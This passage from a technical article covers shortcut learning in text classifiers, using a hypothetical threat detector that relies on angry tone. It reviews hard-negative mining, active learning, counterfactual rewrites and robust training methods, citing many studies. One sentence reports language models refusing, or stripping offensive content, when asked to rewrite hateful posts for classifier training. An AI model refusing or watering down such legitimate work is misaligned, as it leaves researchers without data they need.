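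Earlier researchers had chosen the negatives in both datasets by rules of thumb, such as pairing questions on similar topics. A BERT model trained on the Quora data was 82.5% accurate on test pairs chosen in the same way, but its average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) on all possible pairs was 2.4%. For example, it confidently matched a question about overcoming seasonal depression with one about problems in puberty, because the training data contained so few unrelated pairs.

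Mussmann and colleagues then simulated collecting new training data in rounds, each time adding the pairs for which the current model's probability was closest to 50%. Average precision rose to 32.5% on the Quora task and 20.1% on the other. The increase is large, though part of it may come from the different model design they used for this experiment. The Quora data lacked easy negatives, while the company's data lacks hard ones, but in both cases the missing negatives are the ones that cause false alarms in use.

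### Five ways to find or make hard negatives

A company that has no classifier yet can't get counterexamples from a classifier's mistakes, but it can look for texts that resemble the positives. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* used patterns such as "can't sleep" to find posts describing symptoms, and it lists five ways to get negatives for each symptom. The right-hand column gives an invented equivalent for threats.

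| Method | Depression symptoms | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the keyword, drop the complaint | A post that mentions "sleep" without a sleep problem | "This deadline is killing me" |
| Change who the text is about | "I" becomes "she" | "He told me he would break my legs" |
| Use positives for a different label | A post about another symptom | "You are all useless idiots" |
| Negate the pattern | "tired" becomes "never tired" | "I'm furious, but I would never hurt you" |
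| Use neutral or positive texts | Tweets from a sentiment dataset | "Thanks, the parcel arrived" |

Changing the pronoun in a distressed post or adding a negation is most useful against a shortcut based on tone, because it alters only a few words and leaves the distressed tone intact. Neutral and positive texts are the least useful because they strengthen the shortcut.

The same study also filtered its positive examples, since a pattern can match a post that doesn't describe the writer's own symptom. It removed posts that were hypothetical, were about someone else, or had a negation before the pattern. It also removed posts with a happy tone. Many of those were probably false matches, but some may have been cheerful posts by people who really couldn't sleep, which are the counterexamples a classifier needs most. The company would make the same mistake if it discarded politely worded threats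 as probable labeling errors.

The finished system used the scores of nine symptom detectors to judge whether a user was depressed. When trained on one collection of Reddit users, it had an F1 of 0.64 on other users from that collection and 0.41 and 0.35 on two different collections. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 0.82 on the first collection but only 0.15 and 0.22 on the others. The system's smaller drop can't be attributed to the hard negatives alone, because the system also had to base its decision only on symptoms.

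### Threats mislabeled as non-threats

Mining adds mislabeled examples if developers treat every flagged text as a false alarm. Of the company's 2,271 flagged messages, 180 are real threats. If developers added all the flagged messages to the training set as negatives without reading them, only 7.9% would be mislabeled. But those would be nine tenths of all the threats in 100,000 messages, and retraining would teach the model to stop flagging them.

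A negative example is more likely to be mislabeled if it closely resembles a positive. Mussmann and colleagues had assumed that any pair of questions not marked as duplicates was a negative. When they read 100 pairs that their model had apparently flagged as duplicates by mistake, they found that the assumed label was wrong for 28% of the pairs with similar wording and 8% of the others.

Dixon and colleagues could assume their passages were not toxic because they came from published encyclopedia articles. They checked 1,000 of them, and 99.5% were not toxic. This assumption is reasonable for a source in which the target concept rarely occurs, but not for messages that a classifier has picked out as likely threats.

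Developers of search engines have the same problem, because passages that look like wrong answers to a query are often correct answers that nobody has labeled. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes how developers can discard suspicious negatives or rescore them with a slower, more accurate model. Such measures raised a retrieval score from 81.9 to 84.1 on one collection of search questions. Large language models can also check the negatives, but this takes much more computation.

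A language model could help the company in the same way by giving a second opinion on each label. But large models can share mistakes, as Wang and Song found, so agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. People should still read the messages on which a model and a labeler disagree, along with a sample of the rest.

### Learning the templates of a test

Developers may want to train on a challenge set such as HateCheck because it contains many counterexamples. Röttger and colleagues suggested that developers could write extra training texts resembling the tests their model had failed, but warned that such data "might introduce other unforeseen biases" (quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

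In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on one of two collections of tweets and then on about half of the HateCheck texts. In some runs they left one of the 29 groups of HateCheck texts out of the training data, and in others they left out a whole class of related groups, such as all the texts that involve negation. Accuracy on the left-out texts rose when they were a single group but not when they were a whole class, so the model had learned little about kinds of text it hadn't seen.

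The model got worse at classifying ordinary tweets, and some of its new mistakes seem to reflect how Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck. All of HateCheck's texts with spaces between the letters of words are hateful, because they test whether a classifier can recognize disguised hate. After the model was trained on them, its probability that a tweet asking for a scholarship was not hateful fell from 98.5% to 1.4%, apparently because the writer had put a space between every letter. All of HateCheck's texts with threatening language are hateful too, and the probability of the correct label for a harmless tweet that boasted about shooting fell from 98.2% to 0.4%.

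In both cases, the new training data had removed one shortcut and supplied another. To avoid this, the company should make sure every pattern it adds appears with both labels. If it adds 50 complaints that begin "I am sick of", it should also add threats that begin that way. It should also write its training examples separately from its test examples, and leave some kinds of message out of training entirely. Otherwise, a high test score may only mean that the model has learned the templates.

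### When hard negatives reduce recall

Hard negatives can also make a classifier flag too few texts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents*, Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT to find paragraphs that require a dam's owner to protect the environment, for example by building a fish passage. The test set had 5,860 paragraphs, of which 753 contained such a requirement. To reduce false alarms, they retrained the classifier with 300 artificial paragraphs of six types that used the language of requirements without imposing any.

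| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 63.1% | 69.5% |
| Recall | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| Obligations missed | 60 | 161 |
| F1 | 0.748 | 0.738 |

The retrained detector raised about 146 fewer false alarms but missed 101 more obligations. A second system sorted the flagged paragraphs into categories, and their combined final score did not change. Yoon and colleagues kept the original detector, because missing an obligation is worse than checking an unnecessary paragraph.

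These figures compare the detectors at one threshold each, so they don't show whether retraining made the detector better or only less likely to flag text. To find out, one could raise the original detector's threshold until its recall also falls to 78.6% and then compare precision. If the original's precision is just as high, adding the hard negatives gave no improvement over raising the threshold.

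Adding negatives lowers a model's scores even if it learns nothing else, because positives become rarer in the training data. In the company's example, mining changes the training set from equal numbers of threats and non-threats to 1,180 threats and 3,091 non-threats. This shift alone lowers the log-odds of a typical message by about 1 nat, so a message that used to score 70% now scores about 47% and falls below a 50% threshold.

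Li, Li and Gao (2026) saw something similar in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, where they trained a language model to mark 24 factors, such as hopelessness or lack of social support, in Reddit posts about suicide. An extra round of training on the model's hardest errors improved its ranking of the posts but reduced its average F1 by 0.123. Of these two measures, only F1 depends on thresholds, so the model's scores had probably shifted relative to them. Choosing new thresholds might have recovered much of the loss.

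A new threshold can't fix overcorrection, in which the model learns to treat a cue as evidence against the label. The company is unlikely to overcorrect for anger, because after mining, its training set would need more than 10,000 angry non-threats before anger alone indicated a harmless message. But it could easily overcorrect for a particular word. If 60 training threats contain "kill" and the company adds 300 complaints such as "this deadline is killing me", only one in six messages with the word is a threat, although threats make up more than a quarter of the training set. The model may then learn to treat "kill" as evidence that a message is harmless. Yoon and colleagues' detector may have learned in the same way to treat the language of obligations as evidence against its label.

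Overcorrection can also make a classifier flag more harmless texts. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), people repeatedly wrote texts that the current hate speech model would get wrong, and the researchers retrained the model on them. The second model recognized 91% of the hateful texts in HateCheck but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first model. The fourth model recognized 95% and 93%. Further rounds can therefore correct the problem, at least if they supply both kinds of text. The high final scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, because some of the new training texts targeted the same weaknesses as HateCheck.

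### Finding the calm threats that a first search missed

Adding more calm threats to the training data would counter the loss of recall, but mining false alarms finds hardly any. The classifier flagged 9 of the 20 calm threats in the company's 100,000 messages. The other 11 are among the 97,729 unflagged messages, so someone reading these at random would have to read almost 9,000 for each calm threat they found.

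Yoon and colleagues suggest active learning as an alternative to artificial hard negatives. In this approach, the model's uncertainty determines which texts people label next. Mussmann and colleagues achieved their gains this way. But Silcock and Löwe (2026) found in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that uncertainty can be a poor guide when the first search for positives has missed a whole kind of text.

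The researchers used about 39,500 social media comments, of which 1.3% contained hate speech against a religious group. They began with 50 hateful comments and 50 others. All the hateful ones were about Muslims, as if a keyword search had found only those. In each of ten rounds, a selection method chose 100 more comments for labeling, and the researchers retrained a small model related to RoBERTa on everything labeled so far. They measured recall separately for hate against Muslims and hate against other religious groups. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

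| How the method chose comments | Recall, Muslims | Recall, other groups | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to a probability of 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| At random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Farthest from any labeled comment | 30% | 16% | 0.10 |
| Easiest to tell apart from labeled comments | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

Choosing the comments that the model was least sure about worked worse than choosing at random. A model trained only on hate against Muslims classifies hate against other groups as harmless with high confidence. Its probability for those comments is far from 50%, so the method seldom selects them and the model doesn't learn to detect them.

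The most successful method, discriminative active learning, trains a second classifier to distinguish labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then selects the unlabeled comments most clearly unlike the labeled set. It does not use the original model's probabilities. On average it found 101 hateful comments, 94 of them about the groups missing from the first search. The uncertainty method found 69, and 39% of those were about the missing groups.

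Precision stayed below 20% for every method, so even the best one left the company's kind of problem largely unsolved. Silcock and Löwe also can't explain why selecting the comments farthest from any labeled one did no better than random selection, even though this method ignores the probabilities too. The bias of the first search doesn't always matter. When they repeated the experiment with news articles, starting with world news and then searching for sports, nearly every method found about 90% of the sports articles, and the uncertainty method had the highest F1. But news topics are much easier to tell apart than hateful and harmless comments, and calm threats are probably closer to the comments in difficulty.

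The two uses of active learning therefore need different methods. A classifier that relies on anger gives many angry non-threats a middling or high score, so selecting uncertain or flagged messages will find them. It gives most calm threats a very low score, so the same selection will miss them. Discriminative selection might find more calm threats, but nobody has tested it on tone. It could also fail, because the model may represent a calm threat much like the hundreds of calm non-threats already in the training set.

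Unlike the developers Silcock and Löwe have in mind, who don't know what their first search missed, the company suspects that calm threats are missing, so it can search for them directly. It could set aside the angry messages, rank the calm ones by the classifier's score, and read the highest-scoring ones first. The calm messages have much the same tone, so differences in their scores must come mostly from something else, including whatever the classifier has learned about intentions. In the example, 9 of the 104 calm messages the classifier flags are threats, compared with about 1 in 4,700 of all calm messages. The company could also collect messages that employees reported as frightening, since a recipient may recognize "I will be there" as a threat when a classifier doesn't.

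## Rewriting texts so that tone and label come apart

Real messages include plenty of angry non-threats but very few calm threats. The company can create the missing examples by rewriting messages it has already labeled. It can pay people or use a language model to do the rewriting, and each method introduces its own errors into the training data.

### Two kinds of rewrite

The company tested its classifier with two kinds of edit, one that changes a text's tone but keeps its label and one that changes the content so that the label flips. Both can also produce training data. The table shows each edit applied to the same angry threat.

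| Version | Message | Tone | Threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "You ruined me and I will break your legs for it" | Angry | Yes |
| Tone rewrite | "Because of what happened to my business, I am going to break your legs" | Calm | Yes |
| Content rewrite | "You ruined me and I will never forgive you for it" | Angry | No |

A model can learn from the tone rewrite that a threat need not be angry, and from the content rewrite that an angry message is not necessarily a threat. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) describe label-preserving edits as making a model less sensitive to changes that don't affect the correct label, and label-flipping edits as making it more sensitive to changes that do.

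Suppose the company adds one rewrite for each of the 1,000 messages in its first training set. Either kind of rewrite brings the total to 500 messages in each of the four cells. For example, content rewrites of the 450 angry threats add 450 angry non-threats to the 50 already there. A rule based on anger alone would then be right only half the time.

Tone rewrites leave a text's other correlations with the label in place. If most of the threats happen to mention money, their calm versions will mention it too, so money still predicts the label. A content rewrite keeps the mention of money but flips the label. Anything the editor leaves alone, such as the topic, spelling or length, then appears about equally often with both labels. Content rewrites can therefore remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but they also make relevant evidence look useless if editors never change it.

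### Edits by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, introduced training data made by crowd workers who rewrote the content of existing texts. They asked workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers added sarcasm or qualifiers, and one changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The finished dataset paired 2,440 original reviews with one revision each, and 1,707 of these pairs were for training.

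The table shows accuracy for BERT and for a simple linear classifier that uses word frequencies.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

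The last two rows use the same amount of data. Replacing half of the originals with revisions lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on revised ones. Linear models trained only on originals had associated "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers didn't change such words when revising, so the words no longer predicted the label in the combined data.

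The 9-point gain may be partly due to the workers' writing style. They wrote the revised reviews in both the training set and the test set, and another BERT model could distinguish revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. The gains were smaller but consistent on texts from other sources, which are a fairer test. With equal amounts of training data, adding revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

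### What editors leave alone

The same approach did less well on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports that adding edited pairs helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. The edited pairs could also make models less robust on challenge examples.

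One explanation, from Joshi and He, is that if editors change only one of several relevant features, the others appear with both labels and look irrelevant. Suppose the company's editors always remove a threat by replacing the violent verb, so that "I will break your legs" becomes "I will call your manager". The words "I will" then appear in both threats and non-threats, and the model may learn to ignore them. It could then flag "I would never break your legs" because it uses violent verbs as a shortcut instead of anger.

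Joshi and He tested the idea by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI pairs, half of them originals and half edited versions that differed only by inserted words. This model scored 79.3% on new pairs with insertions, while a second model, trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs, scored 74.9%. But on pairs whose edits changed a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second scored 69.3%. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that editing too few of the relevant features can be worse than editing none.

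With the total number of examples fixed, using more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. Adding more edited data soon stopped helping, and once the training set exceeded about 2,000 examples, ordinary data worked better. The edits also tied negation more closely to contradiction. On pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data, compared with 63.3% for ordinary data.

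The film reviews may have benefited more because they are long and people can reverse an opinion in many ways. Threats are probably closer to the sentence pairs, since a few words often determine the label. The company should therefore ask for varied edits that change who intends the harm, whether the sentence negates it, whether the writer is quoting someone, and what the writer plans to do. It could also allow larger changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data than people's minimal edits.

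Comparing rewritten texts with the same number of ordinary texts also assumes that ordinary texts are easy to get, which isn't true of calm threats. An employee would have to read about 5,000 random messages to find a calm threat, but could probably rewrite an angry one to sound calm in a few minutes.

### Rewrites by language models

Harmful language is closer to the company's problem than film reviews are. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect sexism and hate speech. When they replaced some of the original training texts with people's edits, keeping the amount of training data the same, performance fell on texts from the same source but rose on nearly all the collections from other sources. Edits by ChatGPT worked almost as well, while edits by two smaller models did poorly.

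The smaller models often failed to flip the label. One changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is still sexist. Sen and colleagues nevertheless gave every rewrite the opposite label, to see how well the process would work without human checks.

ChatGPT's version was "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." This flips the label, but it also removes the dislike. If a model rewrote the company's angry threats this way, it would produce additional calm non-threats, which would strengthen the anger shortcut. The company has to check the tone of every content rewrite as well as its label.

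Language models may also refuse to write offensive text. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) reports that when models were simply asked to clean up and explain hateful posts, they often refused or removed the profanity and hateful framing that the classifier needed. The researchers had to ask the models explicitly to keep it. The company might need similar instructions to prevent a model from removing the threat when it rewrites a message in a calm tone.

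Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used 14,631 model-written rewrites for training. Román Jaimes first looked for phrases in SNLI that almost always accompany one label. For example, "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times in the second sentence of a pair, always with the label "contradicts". GPT-5-mini then edited the first sentence to flip the label and left the phrase in place. A panel of models checked each rewrite, and Román Jaimes discarded any on which they disagreed.

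Training only on rewrites and their originals risks making a model forget what it learned from ordinary data. Each training pass therefore mixed them with an equal number of ordinary examples, newly drawn each time. A small relative of BERT classified both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

Models used to judge whether a rewrite has flipped a text's label can differ widely from people. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people who read model-written rewrites of news stories, film reviews and sentence pairs. Even the best judge's estimate of how many rewrites had flipped the label differed from the people's by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The film-review rewrites came in ten sets, which varied by the model and method that produced them. People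 thought that between 42% and 73% of the rewrites in each set had flipped the opinion, and in nine of the ten sets every judge model gave a higher figure.

Human judgments were also an imperfect standard, because people agreed with each other only moderately and inserted keywords may have misled them. One rewrite added "stock market" to a baseball report, which made it a confusing sports story rather than a business story. Judges that were unrelated to the rewriting model and not fine-tuned on the task came closest to the human answers. In Román Jaimes's study, GPT-5-mini wrote the rewrites and was also one of the judges.

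Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on 500 original texts, with and without a rewrite of each. Adding the rewrites raised accuracy on film reviews from 77.9% to between 78.0% and 87.5%, depending on which models wrote and judged them. On news stories that models had rewritten and people had labeled, accuracy was 30.7% without the training rewrites, and adding them lowered it for all 35 combinations of writer and judge.

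The model without rewrites had half as much training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether 500 rewrites are better than 500 newly labeled texts. Román Jaimes doesn't make that comparison either. *CORE* (2022) controlled for the amount of data by adding the same number of ordinary examples from the same domain.

### Removing emotion instead of varying it

Another approach is to remove the shortcut from every text. Wan and colleagues, who had misled false-news detectors by reversing the link between sentiment and truth, tested a remedy called the Shortcut Mitigation Framework (SMF). A language model rewrites each text before the detector processes it, both in training and in use. It has three versions:

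- **Paraphrase** restates the text with the same content.
- **Summary** keeps the facts and leaves out sentiment and intonation.
- **Neutral** keeps the content but makes the text emotionally neutral.

The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets, with BERT first and DeBERTa second in each cell. In the first three rows, the test data reversed the link between the shortcut and the label. In the last two, Wan and colleagues tried to do the same with the writer's apparent age or gender, but the rewrites hardly differed, so there was almost no shortcut to learn.

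| Shortcut | No SMF | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 9.1 / 19.2 | 14.7 / 22.7 | 40.0 / 45.4 | 34.9 / 44.0 |
| Formality | 8.8 / 6.7 | 58.6 / 52.5 | 55.9 / 48.6 | 57.1 / 50.6 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 / 6.4 | 63.4 / 56.9 | 45.2 / 33.6 | 49.1 / 41.5 |
| Author's age | 73.4 / 74.6 | 71.1 / 71.9 | 71.7 / 69.5 | 71.8 / 72.2 |
| Author's gender | 74.3 / 74.0 | 71.5 / 71.9 | 70.5 / 69.8 | 71.1 / 72.8 |

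Wan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 838%, but from very low starting scores. Guessing would score about 50%, and no version of SMF brought BERT or DeBERTa up to that level when sentiment was the shortcut. The three detectors built to resist bias did little better. With the best version of SMF for each, they scored 40.0% to 51.0% on sentiment, 57.4% to 63.1% on formality and 63.9% to 67.7% on word choice.

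Some sentiment remained after the rewriting. Positive and negative versions of one story described young men cleaning up after a riot. The summary of the positive version said they were helping to restore order, while that of the negative version said they were "forced to clean up" and mentioned destruction and chaos. Applying two versions of SMF in turn removed more of the sentiment. On AntiVax, the tweets about vaccines, DeBERTa scored 44.8% with neutral rewriting alone, 58.0% with summaries alone, and 66.8% to 69.2% with both, depending on the order.

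The rows for age and gender best show how SMF affects accuracy when there is little to fix. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 5.1 points, probably because rewriting sometimes changed whether a story was true. SMF also requires a language model to process every new message, so it loses much of the speed that makes a small classifier attractive.

Neutralizing sentiment makes sense for false news because a false story remains false in any tone. But emotion can be part of what makes a text abusive. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example "I know these people. They are disgusting", which may no longer be abusive without its last word. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes using language models to turn hate speech into non-toxic text with the same meaning, which changes the label if the classifier is meant to detect toxicity.

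Only some threats remain recognizable when rewritten in a neutral tone. "I will break your legs" is a threat in any tone, but a neutral version of "You'll regret this" might be "You may be dissatisfied with the outcome", which loses the evidence that someone intends harm. SMF also rewrites the messages that the deployed classifier receives, so the classifier cannot recover that evidence. It is safer to add rewrites to the training data and leave new messages unchanged. The company should still rewrite only messages whose wording clearly determines the label. If it balanced the ambiguous ones too, the classifier would learn to ignore anger even where it is useful evidence.

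### When the rewriting model's style becomes the shortcut

Suppose a language model makes content rewrites of only the company's 450 angry threats. Every model-written message in the training set is then a non-threat. A classifier that flags angry messages unless they sound model-written would classify 1,350 of the 1,450 training messages correctly. But people write the messages it would see in use, so there it would again be detecting anger rather than threats.

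Classifiers can pick up such differences easily. Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite news with three general prompts, which asked for a paraphrase, a more convincing version or a full news story. When the choice of prompt indicated the correct label in training but the wrong one in the test, BERT's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 17.3%. The prompts sometimes led Llama 3 to invent details, so the texts differed in more than style. Summarizing the texts with SMF raised accuracy only to 44.1%.

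Wan and colleagues rewrote both true and false stories so that whether a story had been rewritten would not reveal its label. The company should also rewrite both threats and non-threats, but content rewrites alone are not enough. The next table shows the company's first training set with one content rewrite of each message.

| Cell | Written by people | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Angry threat | 450 | 50 |
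| Calm threat | 50 | 450 |
| Angry non-threat | 50 | 450 |
| Calm non-threat | 450 | 50 |

Anger and the model's style together predict the label, though neither does alone. A classifier that flagged angry messages written by people and calm messages written by the model would label 1,800 of the 2,000 messages correctly, the same 90% accuracy the anger detector had before the rewriting.

Román Jaimes's data could have a similar weakness. A second sentence containing "nobody is" usually contradicts the first sentence if that sentence is original, but follows from it if a model wrote it. The same process produced the test pairs, so a classifier that recognized the model's edits could still score well on them. But the edits changed only a few words, so there may be little style to recognize.

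A more thorough remedy is to have a language model write four versions of each message: a paraphrase, one that changes only the tone, one that changes only the content, and one that changes both. The 1,000 original messages then produce 1,000 model-written texts for each combination of tone and label, so tone doesn't predict the label among these texts. Anger would still be correlated with threats in the originals, so the company should also add the angry non-threats it found in real messages. Real calm threats will remain scarce, and the company should keep some of them for testing.

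The company can check how recognizable the rewrites are by training a separate classifier to tell them from the originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the rewrites have little distinctive style for the threat classifier to learn. Higher accuracy would mean that the threat classifier could use style as a shortcut, but wouldn't show whether it does. To find out, the company has to test the threat classifier on human-written angry non-threats and calm threats, and keep those messages and all their rewrites out of the training set.

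## Changing the training method or the instructions

Mining and rewriting change the training data. The company could instead keep the messages it has and change how training uses them, or give the model a written definition of a threat. These methods need few new texts, but most need tone labels or other extra information, and several work poorly when calm threats are scarce.

### Giving the worst cell more weight

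Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average loss, so a cell with few messages has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss in whichever cell has the highest:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $g$ is a cell and $n_g$ is the number of training messages in it. In practice, the training program keeps raising the weight of cells with a high loss.

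Under this rule, a classifier gains nothing by relying on anger alone. The best anger-only classifier for the company's first training set had an average loss of 0.33, but its loss on calm threats and angry non-threats was 2.30. A model that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.69 in every cell, so its worst loss is lower. No anger-only classifier can get its worst loss below 0.69, because more confidence that angry messages are threats means a higher loss on angry non-threats. Only information about what the writer intends can lower the loss in all four cells.

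*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI. The data was divided into six cells by combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. After long training, worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where a model does worst, was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training. By then BERT classified at least 99% of the training pairs in every cell correctly, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. When training was stopped early, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively.

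Group DRO needs a tone label for every training message, but not for the messages the classifier handles after training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid most of that labeling in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary model for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. Then they train a second model on the whole set, with each of those examples repeated several times. In the company's first training set, an anger detector gets exactly the 100 counterexamples wrong. Including nine copies of each would put 450 messages in every cell.

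On CivilComments, where the cells combine toxicity with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims, training twice raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%. Group DRO reached 69.9%, but Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and harmless labels did about as well. On MNLI, training twice reached 72.6%, 4.7 points higher than ordinary training and 5.1 points lower than group DRO.

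The first model's errors are only a rough guide to the counterexamples. On MNLI, 2.2% of the errors came from the worst cell, compared with 1.0% of all training pairs. The method also needs some cell labels, because developers have to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat its errors. When Liu and colleagues made those choices by average accuracy, worst-cell accuracy on bird pictures was 62.5%, compared with 86.7% when they used cell labels. About 119 labeled pictures were enough to make the choices with cell labels.

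The method can also fail when the first model makes too few errors. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their CivilComments tests because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for it to work. Liu and colleagues limit the first model's training partly so that it makes enough errors.

### When a cell is almost empty

Suppose the company trains on 10,000 random messages, which contain about 18 angry threats and two calm ones. To give the two calm threats the same total weight as the 9,481 calm non-threats, group DRO would have to count each calm threat about 4,700 times. The model could then memorize both, and their training loss would be low even if the model missed every new calm threat.

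Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, warns that group DRO can overfit small groups in this way. Sagawa and colleagues trained a bird-picture model whose accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest cell, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each cell's loss, where $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This gives small cells even more weight, but it can't make two messages more varied. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests that too few examples in a cell may limit what group DRO can achieve.

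Training twice fails differently on these messages. A model that relied only on anger would give angry messages a 3.5% chance of being threats, so at a 50% threshold it would flag nothing, and its only errors would be the 20 threats, 18 of them angry. Repeating those threats in the second round of training would have the same effect as a class weight, which leaves the link between anger and threats intact. Liu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with celebrity portraits. Blond women were overrepresented among the errors because blond hair was rare in the data, even though the shortcut gave the right answer for them. The company should therefore balance threats and non-threats before using this method.

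If the training set has no calm threats, a model can flag only messages that are both angry and threatening and still have no loss on the other three combinations of tone and threat. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves a general version of this. Minimizing the worst loss over known groups does not directly control the loss on a group the developer left out, and results for that group can be worse than with ordinary training. Calm threats that only hint at harm could be such a group, even if the company has plenty of explicit calm threats.

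A lower loss in the worst groups doesn't guarantee better predictions either. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a study of models that assign codes and sub-codes to text, standard group DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered F1 by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes. A version with a more stable weighting rule raised both F1 scores by 1.1 points.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on anger may still represent the writer's intentions in its summary vector but give them too little weight. For this case, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tune a model as usual, discard its classification layer, and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every cell, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

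Most of their evidence that the right information survives comes from pictures. They trained a network on birds whose background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures where the background didn't always match, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain gray. So the network had learned to recognize the birds, although it mostly relied on the background. The information was harder to recover when the shortcut always predicted the label and was also far simpler than the intended feature.

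With BERT on CivilComments, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

Ravuru and Srivastava got a similar result on CivilComments without hand-labeled groups. The patterns UNMASK finds are lines of code, so it can run them on every comment and sort the comments into cells automatically. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand labels. BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. A few of the patterns, such as insults, related to tone, but the company would still need people or a language model to label the tone of whole messages.

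The same method did not help on MNLI, where it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava think a new last layer can't correct for patterns of sentence structure that are spread across three labels. Whether a message is a threat also depends on structure, such as who will do what to whom, so this result may be a better guide for the company than the one on toxicity.

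A method called product of experts worked better on MNLI. It trains a small model on the shortcut patterns alone and combines its predictions with the main model's, so the main model gains less from learning the shortcut. One version raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a challenge set of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. But on CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was only 64.7%.

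*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks can discard important attributes in their later layers, so the last layer may lack information the classifier needs. Training the new classifier on selected features from all layers instead improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The smallest cell also limits the size of the balanced set. After mining, the company has 109 calm threats, so the set could contain at most 436 messages, fewer than the 768 numbers in BERT's summary vector. Kirichenko and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They also found that retraining works much better on examples the model didn't see during fine-tuning, so the company would have to keep some of its calm threats out of fine-tuning.

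### Comparing different sources of messages

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data from several sources, with the shortcut more reliable in some than in others, but it doesn't need tone labels. The aim is a model for which the same classification rule is best in every source.

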